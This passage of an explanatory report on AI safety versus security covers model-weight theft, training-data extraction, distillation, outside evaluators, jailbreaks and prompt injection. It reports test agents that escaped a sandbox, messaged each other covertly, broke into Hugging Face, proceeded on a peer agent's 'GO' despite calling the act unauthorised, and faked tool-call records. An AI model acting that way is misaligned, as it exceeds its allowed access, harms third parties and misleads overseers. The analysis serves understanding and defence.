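| Model weights | Rival suppliers, criminals, foreign states | Run the model, strip out its safeguards, search it for training data |
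| Training data | Anyone outside the team that prepares it | Read old patients' letters |
| User data | Other patients, most hospital staff, perhaps the supplier | Read this week's letters |
| System instructions (text that the supplier puts before every request) | Rivals and attackers | Copy the product, or word a letter to get round the instructions |
| Details of safeguards | Attackers | Write messages that slip past the filters |
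| Technical know-how | Rivals | Build a comparable model sooner |

The same person may need access to one kind of confidential information but not another. The supplier's engineers work with the model's weights but seldom need to see a patient's letter, while doctors need the letters but never the weights.

Technical know-how is harder to guard than models or data. In a follow-up to its earlier work on model weights, RAND calls this know-how "algorithmic insights" and points out that a company can keep weights in one secure place, while insights also exist in documents, conversations and people's heads.

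### How secrets get out

The simplest way to obtain confidential material is to steal a file from a server, a backup or a laptop. The speaker in *Security*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, says that some laboratories still keep model weights on researchers' own machines, though this will probably become less common. Stored passwords add to the risk because an intruder can use them to break into other systems. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company found unauthorised access to internal data sets and credentials, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Models Escaped and Hacked a Company in Cybersecurity Test Gone Wrong*. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that the agents also reached hundreds of stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems.

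An insider can take data without breaking in. The contractor in the example has a valid password and a reason to open the archive, and the download looks ordinary in the log unless someone notices that it was 400 times larger than usual.

Training data can also leak through the model. Training adjusts the weights to make the training text more probable, and the model can end up storing some passages nearly word for word, especially those that occur many times. An attacker can type the beginning of a typical letter, let the model continue, repeat this thousands of times and pick out the continuations to which the model assigns unusually high probability. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues did roughly this in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021). They checked 1,800 promising outputs of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and found memorised training text in 604. Carlini also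 spoke about attacks that extract personal information from a model and others that steal parts of a production model, at a workshop described in Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024).

The last route, distillation, leaves both files and records untouched. It means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A rival of the hospital's supplier could write 50,000 fictitious letters, send them to the assistant, and train a cheaper model to reproduce its bookings. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller versions. A competitor that distils another developer's model without permission gains much of that model's capability without obtaining its weights.

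### Matching protections to routes

| Protection | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | People and programs without permission | Insiders who have permission |
| Encryption in storage | A thief who takes a disk or a backup | Anyone who also gets the key, and the moment of use |
| Encryption in use | Staff of the cloud company, spyware on the host computer | Whatever the model reveals in its answers |
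| Query limits | One account that asks millions of questions | Thousands of accounts that each ask a few hundred |
| Differential privacy | Recovery of one person's record from the model | Theft of the original letters, copying of abilities |

Besides requiring a login, the supplier can require two people to approve any download of the weights and can cap the traffic that leaves the servers. At a limit of 10 megabits per second, a one-terabyte file takes more than nine days to transfer, which gives staff time to notice. The assistant's bookings are short texts, which the same connection can carry easily. RAND's guide to the life cycle lists secure storage as a task for all four stages and applies it to logs as well as data.

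Encryption in storage makes a file unreadable to anyone without the key. But a computer can't ordinarily calculate with encrypted weights, so it has to decrypt them first, and an intruder on the machine can then read them. Encryption in use reduces this risk with special processors that keep the contents of memory encrypted and decrypt them only inside the chip. Before the supplier releases the key, the processor sends a signed statement of which software it is running. If someone has altered the software, the statement doesn't match what the supplier expects, and the supplier withholds the key.

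### Differential privacy

Restricting access does nothing about a model that has memorised a letter and then answers questions from the public. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced differential privacy in 2006 to limit how much anyone can learn about one person from a result computed on many people's data. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

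for every set S of possible results and any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record. The procedure has to include some randomness. If ε is 0, the result has the same probabilities with and without the record, and nobody can learn anything about that record from it. A larger ε permits a larger difference.

An example shows what a value of ε means. The hospital wants to release a list showing whether each patient has a drinking problem. For each patient, software reports the true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite with probability 1/4. A "yes" is then three times as likely for a patient who has the problem as for one who doesn't, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. Suppose an employer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular patient has the problem. If that patient's entry is "yes", the odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, and the chance rises to 25%. The employer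 has learned something, but the entry is still probably false. The hospital can still recover the overall share of patients with the problem. If 30% of the entries are "yes", the true share is about 10%, because 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 90% = 30%.

When training a neural network, developers limit how far any single example can move the weights in one step and add random noise to each step. The usual privacy guarantee also adds a small term, δ, to the right-hand side of its inequality to allow for rare outcomes that break the privacy bound.

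At ε = 8, the factor is almost 3,000, and the employer's estimate could rise from 10% to 99.7%. An actual attacker may learn much less, since the formula gives only an upper limit, but a supplier who advertises "differential privacy" without stating ε has promised very little. The limit also depends on what the guarantee covers. If it covers one letter and a patient has twenty letters in the archive, the limit for the patient is 20ε. With ε = ln 3, the factor becomes 3^20, about 3.5 billion.

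Adding noise to protect privacy can make a model less reliable, because noise that hides one patient's letter also hides patterns that appear in only a few letters. Reliability would probably fall most for the eye clinic, which already had too few examples.

### RAND's five levels for model weights

Access control and encryption that keep out an amateur can still fail against an intelligence service. To compare how well systems are protected, the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the kind of attacker a system can probably withstand.

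| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state-level institutions in their standard operations | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
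| SL5 | The most capable such institutions in their top-priority operations | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarizes a report, co-written by the security company's chief executive, that identifies 38 distinct attack routes and estimates which attackers could use each one. An attacker needs only one open route, so a laboratory that lets an unvetted contractor into its server room depends on that contractor's honesty, even if its encryption is excellent.

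The laboratories' positions on this scale in 2025 and 2026 are not publicly known. The FAR.AI speaker gives an estimate but first notes that nobody states the levels publicly. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 recommends protection roughly in line with SL2, SL3 or SL4 for models with various dangerous capabilities, but these recommendations don't show which level has been achieved.

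Anthropic uses a different scale with a similar name. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as its first model under "ASL-3" protections. Anthropic's levels are based on how dangerous a model might be, while RAND's are based on how strong an attacker is, so ASL-3 is not equivalent to SL3.

Work on SL5, the top security level, is at an early stage. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn it into requirements for data centres, and it calls for rules that developers can update and that don't severely reduce their productivity.

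### Copying on an industrial scale

Even a laboratory at SL5 would have to let customers use its model, and the answers they receive can be used to copy it. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying its Claude models this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports a total of more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries* (2026), DeepSeek had over 150,000 exchanges, Moonshot over 3.4 million and MiniMax over 13 million.

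That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, about what a busy programmer might need in a few weeks. A limit on each account would have to be very low to stop this, and it would affect paying customers first. Anthropic says that resellers mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests, and that one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those it lost.

The counts and the attribution are Anthropic's own claims. The company says it identified the laboratories from internet addresses, request data and similar reports from industry partners. It also has an interest in the matter because it has consistently backed export restrictions on China, as Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) notes. OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek in a letter to a US congressional committee on 12 February. Computer Weekly's *US artificial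 intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* adds that many people accuse the same American developers of training on others' data without permission.

By September, Anthropic was accusing seven laboratories of distillation attacks and attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarises a news report. That figure is more than nine times the February total for three companies.

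The same month, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint warning about the copying of American models, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They name six companies and call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. The advisory describes a grey market of "transfer stations", which are intermediaries that hide where requests come from, and software that switches to another path when a provider blocks one.

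A joint government advisory is more credible than a company's complaint, but this one contains an error. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, yet GPT-5 came out in August 2025, months after R1. The error doesn't refute the main charge, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory's details.

Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* points out that nobody knows how much of the ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3 comes from distillation and how much from its developers' own ingenuity.

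Reasoning traces are especially valuable to someone copying a model because they show how it reached an answer. In October, the security firm Xint said that a flaw in OpenAI's "compaction" process had let its researchers move reasoning traces from one model to another. Townsend (2026) reports in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that this could make distillation cheaper. Xint showed a possible method, which is weaker evidence than a case of someone using it to copy a model.

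The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that providers share information about suspected copiers, "subtly alter responses" to them, and watch for new accounts that immediately run at full capacity. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns* reports that Anthropic's measures include detection of suspicious traffic and stricter identity checks.

Altering answers to users suspected of copying a model is a risky defence. A hospital that opens an account and processes a backlog of 10,000 letters on the first day looks a lot like a copier. If the provider quietly makes the answers worse to protect its secrets, the hospital will have a reliability problem it can't detect. Refusing the requests openly would be safer for patients, although it would also alert a real copier.

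### Secrecy and outside checks

Secrecy protects the supplier's model, but the hospital would like independent confirmation that the assistant is reliable. Outside researchers can do only limited testing as ordinary customers. Sending thousands of letters to measure error rates may trigger the same alarms as an attempt to copy the model, and may break the terms of use. Speakers at the 2024 workshop wanted legal "safe harbours" for such researchers. Developers can go further in three ways.

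| | Published weights | Confidential audit | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can check | Anyone with enough computing power | An organisation that the company lets in | A team that works inside the company |
| What they see | The finished model, often without its training data | Selected documents, data and interviews | Some internal systems, over weeks or months |
| What the public can repeat | Tests of the model | Very little | Very little |
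| What the company risks | It gives up the secret for good | A leak by the auditors | A leak by a larger circle of insiders |

Publishing a model's weights can help keep other information confidential. A hospital, for example, can run an open-weight model on its own computers, so that patients' letters never leave the building. Anyone can also download the model, test it on difficult letters and inspect its internals. Published models can help defenders too. GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, helped contain the break-in at Hugging Face, according to International Business Times' *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026).

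Anyone who holds a model's weights can train away its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. Transformer's main concern about the weights Chinese companies publish is that dangerous abilities will spread to non-state groups. This concern applies much more strongly to a model that can break into computers than to one that sorts letters.

**Confidential audits.** An auditor given access to a company's confidential material can still find fault with the company's claims. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR had access to non-public material and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim.

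When evidence is confidential, readers of an audit may have to take it on trust. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and say which of its findings depended on hidden material. One finding was that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster, which would increase the risks that METR was worried about.

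This is a serious argument for hiding how the speed-up works, but the company could also use it to hide embarrassing evidence, and only METR can tell the difference. METR also depends on the companies' goodwill. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it admits that it refrained from making some unflattering claims and that the need for good working relationships affected how it ran the exercise.

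In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged the same. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". According to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, both companies were still seeking strict control over publications as of 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over whole reports.

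Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but can't veto findings, and METR may question the redactions in public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so evaluators should see it on the public's behalf.

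Evaluators with less access have fewer rights. SecureBio, which reviews biological and chemical risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. The consultancy Accenture, Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator, already had a joint business group with Anthropic. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which evaluators argue against such commercial ties.

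OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their developers' controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the length of Transluce's pilot as six weeks. Apollo can explain publicly how redactions limit its conclusions, but it can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

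Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. In HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, objects that nobody gets access to the company's internal messages and that assessors can have substantive conversations only with pre-approved people. OpenAI answers that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

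The companies have reason to be cautious, because every evaluator is another insider and may later work for a rival. Measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. But the same caution can keep staff from speaking openly. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

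Even unlimited access would not close the gap between tests and real use. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research also describes this gap in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

### Whether safeguards themselves should be secret

Cryptographers have long argued that hiding a defence adds little security. Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. By the same argument, attackers will learn how an AI filter behaves by trial and error, while customers and honest researchers, who don't probe it constantly, never learn how weak it is. Ma and colleagues simulated an attacker that didn't know which defence it faced, and it still got past some defences.

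One argument for keeping the details of a language-model filter secret is that, unlike encryption, the filter has no key. It relies on thousands of learned judgements, some of them wrong, and secrecy stops attackers from inspecting the model's internals to find the errors. They have to probe the live system instead, and each attempt gives the supplier a chance to notice and close the account. Secrecy is also needed when a supplier gives altered answers to people trying to copy its model, because this works only while they don't realise it is happening.

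The reply justifies keeping the filter's weights, its thresholds and the exact test letters secret, but not the filter's existence or failure rate. A supplier can tell the hospital that its filter missed 3 of 100 hidden instructions without revealing which three, and the hospital can then decide whether a clerk has to approve outgoing messages. A fixed rule that lets the assistant write only to addresses in the patient register doesn't need to be secret, provided that attackers can't alter the register.

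## Cases that fit both notions, and whether to keep them apart

Suppliers keep the details of their filters secret because some users try to get past the filters. When a user succeeds, the model, the data and the service stay intact, so it is unclear whether anyone has attacked the system. The table lists three questions about this case and three other cases that fit both notions.

| Case | Where did the cause arise? | Who intended harm? | What suffered? |
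|---|---|---|---|
| A user talks a chatbot out of its refusals | In incomplete training and in the user's request | Usually the user | People outside, while the chatbot keeps working |
| A model obeys an instruction hidden in a letter | In the letter and in the model's inability to separate commands from content | Whoever wrote the letter | Patients' data, then the patients |
| AI agents under test break into another company | In the training, in the test and in flaws in both companies' software | No person | Both companies' computers |
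| Someone misuses an emergency stop | In a feature that works as designed | Whoever presses it | The service, then the people who need it |

### Jailbreaks and the broken guardrail

Suppose a user asks a public chatbot to write an email telling the hospital's patients to pay for their appointments by card, and the chatbot refuses. The user then asks for a scene in a novel in which a persuasive clerk writes such an email, and the chatbot complies. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, quotes a similar trick that produces a fraudulent offer of concert tickets.

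The email is a safety failure if classified by the direction of harm, which runs from the chatbot to the patients, and a security failure if classified by intent. It belongs to external security under the definitions used here, because the user had to manipulate the system to get the email.

Qi and colleagues argue that a model's guardrail is itself a critical property of the system, so an attack that breaks it is a security failure whatever the model then writes. They are responding to critics who doubt that jailbreaks matter much, on the grounds that a model tricked into explaining how to build a bomb gives an answer too naive to be of practical use. On Qi and colleagues' view, researchers can study attacks on guardrails and defences against them without measuring the damage each time. The benefit will come later, when models are more capable, a broken guardrail does more harm, and developers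 need to know how to build one that holds.

One objection is that this argument treats all guardrails alike. A chatbot that swears against its instructions and a chatbot that gives a working recipe for poison have both lost a guardrail, but only the second failure needs urgent repair. To decide which of fifty known jailbreaks to fix first, a developer needs the estimate of harm that the argument sets aside. Qi and colleagues could accept this, since they claim only that the guardrail deserves study in its own right, and they call the hazards from current jailbroken models moderate.

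It is also hard to say who counts as an attacker. Rescorla points out that chatbots sometimes refuse innocent requests, which encourages honest users to try again with a more persuasive prompt. A nurse might ask for the lethal dose of a drug in order to stay below it and, after a refusal, add that a patient is waiting, which is much the same as what a jailbreaker does.

When a model's weights are published, a user can download the model and train away its refusals. The resulting fraudulent email is the same, but the user has altered a copy on his own computer and has not broken through the protections on anyone else's system. Rescorla concludes that policy has to deal with the effects of such misuse, because preventing it is not practical.

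### Hidden instructions with and without an attacker

The white line in the referral letter is an outside attack that works through an internal weakness. The same weakness can cause trouble without an attacker. Suppose a family doctor forwards a letter that still has a note to her receptionist at the bottom: "Please cancel everything for Thursday." The assistant reads the note as a command and cancels the hospital's Thursday clinic. This is a failure of internal security. If a stranger had written the same words to cause chaos, it would be a failure of external security, even though the model would have received the same text and made the same mistake.

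Lin and colleagues describe an overly trusting model as a safety weakness that attackers can exploit. Rescorla argues that both kinds of failure occur because nobody, including the designers, can reliably predict what a model will do with new input. He therefore recommends limiting the damage a model can do, even where there is no attacker.

The hospital could require a clerk's approval before the assistant cancels more than five appointments at once. That would stop both the forwarded note and the stranger's first attempt. But a stranger who learns of the limit will cancel five at a time, which a forwarded note will do only by chance.

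### The attack on Hugging Face

The division is hardest to apply when the attacker is an AI system that has escaped its owner's control. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's technical report, the tests ran in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) with some safeguards switched off to show the models' full ability. Each task required an agent to exploit a particular flaw and retrieve a piece of secret text. The company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these were impossible.

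The agents were supposed to work alone, but they found a way to leave one another messages through an internal service that supplied software packages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks discussed there came from the 198 unsolved ones.

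The agents reached the internet through flaws in the same service and found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly. About 700 agents took part in the attack that followed, from 11 to 13 July. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI emphasizes that the agents were searching for solutions to the tasks, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many already had the right answer by improper means and expected the scorer to disqualify them, but it didn't check for this, so they gained nothing from the attack.

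For Hugging Face, this was an outside attack. In its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), the company described an intrusion by an autonomous agent system and said it had informed law enforcement. It did not yet know which model was responsible. It fixed the vulnerabilities, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, as it would have had to do after a break-in by criminals.

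For OpenAI, the incident was a loss of control, although the company's first announcement on 21 July called it a "security incident" (OpenAI, 2026). The August report has separate chapters on the lessons for security and for alignment. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security. OpenAI was also a victim, since its agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters.

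Intent is difficult to establish here. Fortune (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the models had no malicious intent, and quotes a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". However, METR found that agents joined the attack even though they wrote in their reasoning that it was outside their task and unethical. METR had to rely for much of the analysis on AI tools that it says are often unreliable, but OpenAI published similar examples. In one, an agent held back because the action was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead as if someone with authority had approved. The first agent obeyed an instruction from an untrusted source, much as the hospital's assistant might, but no human attacker had written the instruction.

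The break-in was therefore deliberate but probably not malicious, a combination that the taxonomy of Avižienis and colleagues allows. The definition of external security as protection against people does not cover this case, because no person tried to break into Hugging Face. The definition also has to include protection against software that searches for a way in.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with the testing company Irregular had left the models connected. Fortune (2026) wrote that the models "broke out" of the test environment, but Anthropic says they used an open path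 and made no deliberate attempt to escape.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, though it admits that the distinction is not perfectly sharp. This description fits an internal research model, which stopped once it concluded that its target was real, better than it fits Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised the company as real in all four of its runs and carried on. Anthropic also has an interest in the milder label, since a wrongly configured test is easier to fix than a model's behaviour. The label made no difference to the victims, and neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had noticed the intrusion.

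### The emergency stop as a target

The hospital can give people besides the supplier's engineers access to the pause button, but every additional password is another that somebody can steal. Suppose each authorised person has a 30% chance of being reachable at any given moment, and each password has a 1% chance of being stolen each year. If these events are independent, the figures are as follows.

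| People who can stop the assistant | Chance that none of them is reachable | Chance that a thief gets at least one password in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 1% |
| 5 | 17% | 5% |
| 20 | 0.08% | 18% |

No number of people minimises both risks, so the best choice depends on how much harm a false stop would do. If clerks can take over the bookings for an hour, the hospital should probably give all twenty people access to the button. If an AI system controlled a ventilator, a false stop could kill the patient, so fewer people should have access. Better still, the button could switch the ventilator to a simple fixed program instead of turning it off.

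The conflict eases if stopping and restarting need different permissions. Anyone on duty could pause the assistant, but restarting it would require two named people. Someone with a stolen password could still pause the service repeatedly, so the hospital would have to log each use and be able to block the account. Requiring two people to stop the assistant would make misuse harder, but the clerk on duty at two in the morning would again have trouble stopping it.

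When an alarm stops an AI system automatically, attackers can target the alarm instead of the stop button. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An agent that acts every two seconds can take 900 actions in that time, which helps to explain why the company's long-term aim is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. But anyone who can provoke a false alarm could then stop the system. For a research laboratory, this might mean some wasted computing time. A hospital's AI assistant that reads letters from strangers is more exposed, because a stranger could write a letter designed to set off the alarm.

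AI models, as well as humans, can attack the stop mechanism. Lin and colleagues note that safety mechanisms can become targets, and OpenAI warns after its own incident that models may try to attack the controls around them. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR examined, an agent had faked the recorded command or output of tool calls. The fakes METR noticed were small tests, but a person who relies on such a record to decide when to press the stop button may decide wrongly.

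### The case for keeping them apart

The argument for separation has three premises:

1. Evidence about accidents is poor evidence about attacks.
2. Preventing accidents and preventing attacks require different expertise.
3. Legal responsibility can depend on whether there was an attacker.

If all three are true, those who test, staff and regulate AI systems have reason to treat internal and external security as separate subjects.

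Qi and colleagues defend the premise about evidence by pointing out that accidental failures stay fairly stable once engineers have identified them, so a large enough set of past cases gives reasonable estimates. Attackers, by contrast, keep changing their methods. The standards of success also differ, because one successful attack can discredit a defence, while a measure against accidents is worth having if it prevents most of them. An organisation that applies only the stricter standard may therefore reject a cheap filter that a determined user can get past, even though it protects everyone else. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested image classifiers on damaged photographs and found that a defence attackers had already bypassed still helped considerably with ordinary distortions.

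But this premise holds only if attackers alone search for weak points. OpenAI's agents searched for them without any attacker, and they regained access to the internet one day after the company resumed its cybersecurity tests. Ordinary programs would hardly ever trigger such flaws by chance, so their error rate would have been no guide to this. Capable agents therefore need worst-case testing for internal security too. The two kinds of evidence do differ, but the difference depends on whether anything, including the system itself, is searching for weaknesses.

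OpenAI's response to the attack is some evidence for the premise about expertise. The company brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check key findings, and METR and Redwood Research to study the models' behaviour. Qi and colleagues associate security work with threat modelling and a general view of the system. They associate safety work with the damage a system may eventually do to society, and this work often requires knowledge of how people and institutions behave.

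Specialists can still work in the same department. *For Policy's Sake*, a forum post by a corporate lawyer who wants regulators to distinguish the two terms, anticipates the objection that engineers often work in both areas at once. A strict division could also discourage them from talking to each other. The lawyer offers a framework and asks for criticism, so the post carries less weight than a study of how such teams perform.

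The premise about liability assumes that a user who defeats reasonable safeguards may break the causal link between the developer and the harm, so a court would need to know whether there was an attacker. However, this gives companies a reason to describe their failures as attacks. It also offers little help in the Hugging Face case, where there was no malicious user for OpenAI to blame. And a court can ask whether there was an attacker without a separate regulator for each answer.

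### The case for joining them

Those who favour a single approach also have three premises:

1. Accidents and attacks often have the same cause.
2. A remedy for one can make the other worse.
3. Warnings get lost when different bodies handle the two.

From these they can argue that one body should be responsible for both.

The forwarded note and the stranger's letter share a cause. Lin and colleagues add that one kind of failure can lead to the other. For example, a predictable bias in a model may help someone target disinformation. But many failures are unrelated, and securing the patient records, for instance, will not improve the model's results for the eye clinic. Even failures with a shared cause may need two remedies, since an attacker can get round the limit on cancellations.

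Conflicts between remedies are easier to document. Lin and colleagues mention that openness about a model's workings helps engineers find faults but may also reveal weaknesses to attackers. Training a model to resist attacks can make it less accurate and less fair on ordinary inputs. A repair can also introduce a new vulnerability.

Hugging Face ran into such a conflict during its investigation. It wanted to use leading commercial models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, but the providers' guardrails could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked its requests. This slowed the company down, and it had to use an open-weight model on its own computers instead.

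Someone needs the authority to settle such conflicts, but the teams do not necessarily have to merge. If one team wants a widely accessible stop button and another wants to restrict access to it, their manager at least hears both arguments. A combined team might decide out of habit, and nobody outside it would learn that there had been a choice.

Gaps between organisations can arise when they use the same term differently. Qi and colleagues imagine academics who call for "AI safety" regulation and mean it to include security. Policymakers who are used to separating the two terms may then write rules that leave security out.

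Gaps also open within a company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. In late May, a team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity to the cybersecurity tests, but on-call staff advised that the tests did not need to be stopped. After an outage on 4 July, the security team removed exposed credentials and blocked a known route to higher privileges. The leaders in charge of that response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages to one another. The software had been repaired, but the behaviour that had exposed its flaws continued after the tests resumed on 7 July.

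This is good evidence that divided responsibility is dangerous, but weaker evidence for a merger. Everyone involved already worked for the same company. The responders of 27 June had noticed the improvised message board, so the information got lost within incident response as well as between teams. OpenAI has not said whether the team that saw the activity in May worked on safety or security. Its remedy, which separate teams could also follow, is clearer rules about when staff must raise an alarm, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart.

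### Whether one contains the other

Some authors place one notion inside the other instead of separating or merging them. Qi and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Hendrycks and others that treats many security problems as part of AI safety. The reasoning is that safety means freedom from harm, and an attack is one way harm comes about. A theft that injures nobody is harder to include. If a rival copies the hospital supplier's model weights and never uses them, the theft is a safety problem only if the supplier's loss of secrecy counts as harm. But if that loss counts, "safety" covers almost anything that can go wrong for anyone.

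Qi and colleagues also cite a 2023 definition by Thacker, from the security community, that makes AI safety part of AI security. One could defend this view using the definition of integrity that Qi and colleagues use, in which a system has integrity when it performs its intended function unimpaired and free from unauthorised manipulation. If impairment alone is enough to violate integrity, every malfunction is a security failure, even without an attacker.

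Even this broad reading leaves out systems whose designers intended the wrong thing. The assistant that learned never to involve a clerk works exactly as intended and still harms patients. Safety and security therefore each cover some failures that the other does not, unless one stretches "harm" or "integrity" to include them.

Khlaaf (2023) proposes separating alignment, systems safety and security. The cheating by OpenAI's agents would probably fall under alignment, and the holes in the sandbox under security. Qi and colleagues ask those who manage AI risks to name both safety and security explicitly as aims, so that neither is overlooked when a reader takes "safety" more narrowly than the writer meant it. They do not insist on any one set of definitions.

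## National policy in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States

Legislators, unlike researchers, can't leave the definitions of safety and security open, because they have to decide which duties belong in which rule and who will enforce them. China uses one word for both and mostly divides risks by where the weakness lies. The European Union's AI Act covers failures and attacks in separate paragraphs of one article. In the United Kingdom, a government code treats AI security as a branch of cyber security, while the AI Security Institute also studies models that misbehave without an attacker. The United States federal government has published careful definitions of both terms, but companies are not required to follow them.

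### China: secure, reliable and controllable

The preface to the 2019 white paper by TC260, the Chinese standards committee, cites Xi Jinping's call for the "security, reliability, and control" of AI at a study session of the Communist Party's Politburo. Reliability and control are parts of internal security. The word translated as "security", *anquan*, can also mean safety, so it is unclear from the phrase whether Xi had attackers in mind.

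TC260 turned the demand into eight attributes that technical standards can refer to: confidentiality, integrity, availability, controllability, robustness, transparency, fairness and privacy. It counts the first four among the traditional attributes of cybersecurity, along with non-deniability (nobody can later deny what they did). It argued that AI also needs fairness because algorithms can be biased, transparency because they can be opaque, and robustness because they can be flawed.

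Several of these properties cover both accidents and attacks. Robustness means that a system maintains its performance under outside interference or harsh conditions, and TC260 adds that the system should minimise accidental injuries. Availability includes quick recovery after any incident.

TC260 defines controllability unusually, as the ability to control AI assets so that nobody abuses AI, "intentionally or unintentionally", and says that it includes keeping records and being able to test the system. A hospital that logs every booking and restricts who may use its assistant would largely meet this definition, even if the clerk on the night shift could not pause the assistant. The white paper's closing definition of AI security lists seven of the eight attributes as things to guarantee, but omits controllability. This may be an oversight, given controllability's place in Xi's demand.

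TC260 concludes that AI security is still part of cybersecurity. By that definition, whether the assistant treats eye patients fairly is a cybersecurity question, which most English-speaking engineers would not expect.

### Inherent, application and derivative risks

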